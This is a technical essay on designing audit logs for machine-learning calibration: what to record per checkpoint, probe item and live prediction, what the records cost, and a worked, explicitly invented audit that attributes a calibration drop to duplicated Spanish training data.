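Most of the records an audit needs can't be recreated later, so a team has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong. No standard prescribes a log for this purpose. This design combines the fields that earlier studies turned out to need with the lessons that engineers drew from their own training runs, mostly in 2026. It has four tables: updates, probe results, live predictions and measurement changes. A version number links the first three, and a measurement number links every score to the procedure that produced it.

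### Four linked tables

The updates table has one row for each saved checkpoint and each released version.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Version number and parent version | Which earlier model is the right comparison? |
| Dates in service and share of traffic | Was this version live when calibration changed? |
| Example IDs in training order, with a fingerprint of the data | Did particular examples cause the change? |
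| Optimiser, learning rate, batch size, reward formula | Did the settings change along with the data? |
| Size of the parameter change | Did the parameters change at all, and was the update unusually large? |
| Temperature, thresholds and other corrections | Did the model's own confidence change, or only the correction? |
| Version of any documents the model looks up | Did the answers change because the model read something different? |
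| Manifest | Can anyone repeat the update? |

The manifest lists the code, data, settings, seeds and software behind a checkpoint. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, attaches one to every checkpoint and ties each field to a specific failure. One failure involved an add-on that speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. The main model accepted about 28% of its guesses in an early test but 0.05% in a later one, which used newer software and produced no error message. The cause remains uncertain because Verma had not kept the full launch command from the first test.

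Software should fill in the manifest, because people forget. The appendix of *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) lists one script's fingerprint as "unknown" and several library versions as "not recorded". In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), each of 437 runs read its software versions and hardware from the machine itself. Typing such a list by hand would be impractical for a large system. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted 11,508 indirect software dependencies in a typical set of 48 open-source projects. Some data sources have no version number, so *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) uses a fingerprint of the data files instead.

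The table of probe results has one row for each item at each checkpoint.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Item ID and version of the probe set | Did the same question get a different answer? |
| Raw answer | Would another marking rule change the result? |
| Raw scores or token log probabilities | Could a different temperature have repaired the confidence? |
| Confidence after corrections | What would a user have seen? |
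| Mark: right, wrong or unreadable | Did the model's knowledge change, or only its answer format? |
| Subgroup | Which kinds of question account for the change? |
| Measurement number | Do two scores come from the same procedure? |

Raw answers are worth logging because running the model again may not reproduce them. *Break Step* (2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, exactly reproduced only 13% of one small model's outputs and 7% of another's, even with the same prompts and seed. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) follows the sensible rule that raw records never change and every metric is a derived file that anyone can regenerate from them.

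A log needs a separate mark for cases where the scoring software cannot find an answer in the model's text. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) stores whether each answer was right under 26 ways of running the same test, and counts these cases separately. If a new version gives as many correct answers as before but in a format the software cannot read, a log with only "right" and "wrong" would show a drop in accuracy.

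The live predictions table covers real use.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time of the prediction | Did the forecast come before the outcome? |
| Version that made it | Which update does a bad prediction belong to? |
| Inputs as the model received them | Did the mix of cases change? |
| Confidence shown | How sure did the system appear to its users? |
| Action taken, and when | Did acting on the forecast change the outcome? |
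| Outcome, the date it happened and the date it entered the log | Did the event not happen, or is the case too recent to tell? |
| Reason the outcome is known | Do the checked cases represent the rest? |

Teams are most likely to leave out the last table, which has a row for every change in how they measure calibration.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Date, old setting and new setting | Could the measurement explain a jump on that day? |
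| Exact prompt, including hidden formatting | Did the model receive the same question? |
| Version of the grader and the answer-reading code | Did the marks change while the answers stayed the same? |
| Label rule | Did the definition of a right answer change? |
| Bin rule and metric code | Did ECE change only because of the arithmetic? |
| Serving software and hardware | Did the same parameters give different probabilities? |
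| Scores for the same items under both settings | How much of the jump came from the measurement? |

Verma describes a failure that the prompt field would have exposed. Training and testing used different chat templates, the hidden formatting that software wraps around a user's message. Reward rose during training while test scores fell, and malformed answers were common in testing but absent in training. Logging a fingerprint of the final formatted prompt during both training and testing would have shown the mismatch at once.

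### What each record costs

Probe scores take little space. For a system that chooses among fixed labels, eight 4-byte values per item cover the essentials: the item ID, the answer, the mark, the measurement number, the corrected confidence, and the raw probabilities of the chosen answer, the correct answer and the likeliest wrong one. For 2,000 items, that is 64 KB per checkpoint. Keeping the raw scores for ten labels adds 80 KB.

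A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Resuming training also requires the optimiser's state, which commonly consists of a more precise copy of the parameters and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes each, these bring a checkpoint to 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 GB, which is as much space as 1.5 million sets of probe scores.

| Record | Approximate size | What it allows |
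|---|---|---|
| Probe scores, 2,000 items | 64 KB | Dating a change and recomputing the metrics |
| Raw answers of 1 KB each | 2 MB | Marking the answers again under another rule |
| Replay record | 4 MB | Repeating training steps, given a full checkpoint |
| Parameters only | 14 GB | Scoring an old version on new cases |
| Parameters and optimiser state | 98 GB | Resuming or replaying training |

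The figure for the replay record comes from *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025). The record uses 32 bytes for each small batch, including its random seed, learning rate and step number, plus an ordered list of example IDs. For 20,256 small batches on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the whole record took 4.1 MB, and the starting checkpoint took 11.1 GB. Repeating the run on the same kind of processor reproduced every parameter exactly. This works only if the engineer keeps the record from the start, because nobody can reconstruct it after the run ends.

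### How often to log

The main cost of probe scores is time. Suppose a scoring pass takes $v$ seconds, a training step takes $s$ seconds, and the engineer is willing to spend a fraction $f$ of the training time on scoring. The passes should then be at least

$$k=\frac{v}{f\,s}$$

steps apart. Verma trained an agent that searches several times before answering. Its test pass took about 68 minutes and a training step about 50 seconds, so an overhead of 10% means one pass every 816 steps. Verma's own advice for this case is to test every 500 to 1,000 steps. A probe set with short answers takes much less time, so an engineer can run it often and keep the slow test for occasional use.

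In a run of 100,000 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model, scoring every 500 steps produces 200 sets of scores, which take up 12.8 MB. Full checkpoints at the same interval would take up 19.6 TB, but one every 5,000 steps takes up 1.96 TB. If the scores jump between steps 43,000 and 43,500, the engineer can restart from step 40,000, repeat 3,500 steps and score the model more often along the way.

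The engineer should also save a full checkpoint just before every planned change in the data, learning rate, batch size or reward. An auditor will examine those changes first, and can use the checkpoint to start a replay at the point of the change. After release, the company should keep the parameters of every version that served users, which takes 728 GB a year for weekly updates.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* how much keeping much denser records can slow training. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, published a checkpoint every 100 steps and took a fingerprint of the training state at every step. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. To make this possible, they had to fix the order of every addition, which made training about five times slower than with standard software. The fingerprints took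 another 6 seconds of each 28-second step.

Their run also shows why a fixed probe set is useful. Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, loss on a fixed held-out set fell from 2.65 to 2.61, so the model was still improving. Over the same stretch, the average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 because the mix of text in the batches varied. Without the held-out set, that rise could have been mistaken for damage to the model.

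### An invented audit

The company, model and figures in this example are invented. A company uses a model to sort customers' messages by topic, and sends a message to a person when the model's confidence is below 0.7. Half the messages are in English and half in Spanish. The company updates the model every week, and between March and May the model goes from version 20 to version 26. Over those months, the signed gap on the company's dashboard rises from 0.02 to 0.15.

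The auditor starts with the measurement table, which is quick to check. Its one entry for the period records a change to the company's label rule on 6 May. Under the new rule, when a message is about two topics, only the more urgent one counts as right. The auditor marks the stored May answers again under the old rule, and accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.78 while the gap falls from 0.15 to 0.13. The new rule explains 0.02 of the apparent change, so the rest of the audit uses the old rule.

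Next, the auditor scores both versions on 2,000 labelled messages from March and 2,000 from May. Each cell gives mean confidence minus accuracy.

| | March messages | May messages |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 | 0.82 − 0.77 = 0.05 |
| Version 26 | 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.91 − 0.78 = 0.13 |

The gap rose by 0.11 in total. If the messages had changed first and the model second, the data would account for 0.03 and the model for 0.08. In the opposite order, the model would account for 0.07 and the data for 0.04. Neither order is more correct, so the auditor averages them:

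$$\text{model}=\frac{(0.09-0.02)+(0.13-0.05)}{2}=0.075, \qquad \text{data}=\frac{(0.05-0.02)+(0.13-0.09)}{2}=0.035$$

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in one model's performance among several changes in the data. The shares always add up to the total, but the work grows quickly with the number of causes. Three causes have six possible orders and need eight scores. *TRACE* (2026) compares the two models only on the original data, which here gives 0.07 for the model. That comparison is right for its example, in which a hospital wants to know if a model updated for another hospital's scanners is still safe for its own patients.

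The four cells also show that the two causes had different effects. The updates raised confidence by 0.08 to 0.09 but accuracy by only 0.01. The May messages lowered both versions' accuracy by 0.03 and hardly affected their confidence.

### How precise are the shares?

With 2,000 items and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/2000}$, or about 0.009. If the auditor had tested the two versions on separate samples of this size, the difference in accuracy would have had a standard error of about 0.013.

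Testing both versions on the same messages does better, because most messages are easy or hard for both versions and cancel out. Suppose the versions get different marks on only 100 of the 2,000 March messages, with version 26 gaining 60 right answers and losing 40. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{0.05/2000}$, or 0.005. To match that with separate samples, the auditor would need more than six times as many messages. (This leaves out variation in how much confidence changed from message to message, which usually adds little.)

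Pairing reduces the standard error only for the model's share. The March and May messages are different, so they can't be paired, and the data's share still has a standard error of about 0.013. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.068 to 0.082 for the model and 0.01 to 0.06 for the data. The auditor can be confident that the updates caused most of the decline in calibration, but the size of the data's effect is uncertain.

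### Finding the update and the subgroup

The log has every version's scores on the March messages, which are the company's probe set. These scores show when the model's share appeared.

| Signed gap | v20 | v21 | v22 | v23 | v24 | v25 | v26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| English | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
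| Spanish | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.161 | 0.156 | 0.160 |

The jump came with version 23 and affected only Spanish messages. The live predictions support this. The company gave version 23 to a random tenth of its users for two days before releasing it to everyone. During those days, mean confidence was 0.90 for version 23 and 0.82 for version 22. Both versions were handling the same kind of traffic at the same time, so a change in the messages can't explain the difference.

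The data's share comes from messages about billing, which grew from 20% of the total in March to 35% in May. Version 20 was already overconfident by 0.18 on these and underconfident by 0.02 on the rest. The new mix alone would raise its gap from 0.2 × 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.02 to 0.35 × 0.18 − 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.05, which is the whole change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a general method for separating changes in the inputs, like this one, from changes in the right answers for given inputs.

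### Testing the cause by replay

At step 2,000 of the 6,000 training steps that produced version 23, the engineers raised the learning rate and added a new set of Spanish messages. The list of example IDs shows that 5,000 of those messages appear eight times each, because someone merged several exports without removing duplicates. Repetition is a plausible cause of overconfidence, since Carrell and colleagues found better calibration in networks that saw fresh images at every step. The higher learning rate is another possible cause.

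The engineers saved a full checkpoint before the planned change, so they can replay the last 4,000 steps, changing one thing at a time.

| Replay from step 2,000 | Signed gap, March messages |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.088 |
| Old learning rate | 0.085 |
| 35,000 randomly chosen other rows left out | 0.087 |
| 35,000 surplus copies left out | 0.025 |

The unchanged replay shows that the procedure can reproduce the problem, and the random removal shows that less data does not fix it. The surplus copies account for 0.063 of the 0.069 rise. Donaghy and colleagues used the same substitution method when training became unstable in an earlier version of their model. They replaced five suspected parts in turn, including the data sampler and the learning rate, without effect. The instability disappeared only when they replaced the layers that rounded the parameters to 8 bits.

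To leave rows out, the engineers can copy Abdullah X's system, which replaces each removed example with a zero-weight blank so that the remaining examples keep their batches, seeds and learning rates. Packing the same remaining examples into new batches gave different parameters. Blanks suit this audit better because they change the rest of the training run as little as possible.

An exact replay also depends on using the original run's settings. The training software in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* has a deterministic mode that gives identical results on every run, with no added overhead for models of that size. But training in this mode differs from training in the default mode from the first steps. If the company trained in the default mode, an audit in deterministic mode would reproduce a slightly different run.

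Without an exact replay, the engineers need several seeds. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs on each side of a comparison:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the effect to be detected with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. If the gap varies by 0.01 between seeds, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes four runs per side. An effect of 0.063 would be detectable with a single run, but estimating the variation still requires a second.

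The replay would have been longer if the suspect rows had been scattered. Abdullah X calculates that for $m$ examples at random positions, a replay covers about $m/(m+1)$ of the run on average, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

### Choosing a repair

The quickest fix is to go back to version 22, which would lower accuracy by about one percentage point. This is a reasonable stopgap because the inflated confidence is keeping Spanish messages from the people who should check them.

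A single correction for all messages would work badly, even though the dashboard would look good. Lowering every confidence by 0.09 would bring the overall gap on the March messages to zero, but the model would still be overconfident by 0.07 on Spanish messages and would become underconfident by 0.07 on English ones. A separate temperature for Spanish would work better. Retraining without the surplus copies removes the cause, and it has already worked in the replay.

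Retraining does not fix the overconfidence on billing messages, which was already present in version 20. The company could collect more labelled billing examples or fit a separate correction for them. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a method for estimating how much each input variable contributes to a performance gap, so that engineers can compare changes in data collection with retraining.

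The auditor should test the repaired model on new messages from June. The billing and Spanish patterns came from searching the March and May samples, so a repair designed around those samples will look better on them than it really is. Verma also recommends fixed conditions for releasing a new version, written down before training begins. The company could add one for calibration, such as a rule blocking any version whose signed gap on the probe set rises by more than 0.03 in either language, which would have stopped version 23.

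### Common patterns and how to refute the obvious explanation

The likeliest cause of a pattern is still a guess until it has survived a check that could have proved it wrong.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence jumps with a new version while accuracy stays flat | The update made the model overconfident | The old version shows the same jump on the same cases |
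| Live accuracy falls with no new version | Harder or different cases | Accuracy on the fixed probe set falls too |
| The gap jumps for every version on the same day | A new grader or label rule | The jump remains after marking the old answers again under one rule |
| Unreadable answers become common | A changed prompt or template | The final formatted prompts are identical before and after |
| The probe gap shrinks after an update but the live gap does not | Probe items leaked into the training data | Newly written probe items show the same improvement |
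| Events fall below forecasts after staff start using the model | Staff prevented some of the events | Events fall just as much in a random group whose forecasts staff never saw |
| ECE rises in weeks with few cases | Sampling noise | Equal-sized random samples from busy weeks have a clearly lower ECE |
| The latest month looks bad, then recovers | Some outcomes arrive sooner than others | The dip remains when every case has had the same follow-up time |
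| An unchanged version gives new probabilities | New serving software or hardware | The saved parameters give the same new probabilities in the old software |

Several causes can also combine to produce one pattern, as the label rule, the duplicates and the billing messages did in the audit. Finding one cause is therefore enough only if its measured effect accounts for the whole change.

### When the log itself is wrong

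**Leaked probe items.** Suppose 600 of the 2,000 probe items end up in the training data, and the model becomes certain of their answers and gets them right. A true calibration gap of 0.10 is then measured as 0.07. The company should search each new training set for probe items before the update.

**Outdated probe items.** The right answer to "Which plan includes free delivery?" may change in June. If the answer key stays the same, a model that learns the new fact will lose a mark for it. Each item needs the date when someone last confirmed its answer. When the company replaces items, it should score one version of the model on both the old and new sets, so that an analyst can tell a change in the questions from a change in the model.

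Missing outcomes distort measured calibration when errors are more likely to be logged than right answers. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 800 are right. Customers report all 200 errors, but staff confirm only half of the right answers. The log then contains 400 right answers out of 600, or 67%, so the system appears overconfident by 0.23 when the true figure is 0.10. If staff become busier and confirm only a quarter of the right answers, the apparent accuracy falls to 50% although the system has not changed. Checking randomly chosen predictions avoids this bias, and 500 such checks would estimate the accuracy with a standard error of about 0.018.

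Verma describes training runs that crashed around step 80 because checkpoints had filled the disk. The fix was to keep only the latest two checkpoints, but this deletes the older models that a later audit needs, unless the engineers first copy them elsewhere, as Verma also advises.

Customers of a hosted model may be unable to keep the old version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public list of changes. They add that ordinary monitoring covers speed and error rates and can't trace a change in behaviour to its cause. A customer who regularly ran a probe set would still have three of the four cells in the comparison, missing only the old model on new data. In the invented audit, the customer could use those three cells to attribute 0.07 to the model and 0.04 to the data, but couldn't check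 whether taking the changes in the other order would give the same split.

**Wrong version names.** In another trap Verma lists, a program loads an outdated copy of the parameters from another folder, and the log gives the intended version instead of the one that ran. To prevent this, the program should calculate a fingerprint of the parameters it has loaded and log it beside the name. Large models often consist of several files, and the fingerprint has to cover all of them. For one model in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, the recorded fingerprint covers a single file, and the archive labels it as such so that nobody mistakes it for a check of the whole model.

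If engineers fix a mistake in the log by overwriting the entry, nobody can tell later which decisions relied on the wrong value. Verma keeps contradicted results in place, marks them as retracted and adds the reason. A calibration log can do the same with a new row that gives the corrected value, the date and the number of the row it corrects.
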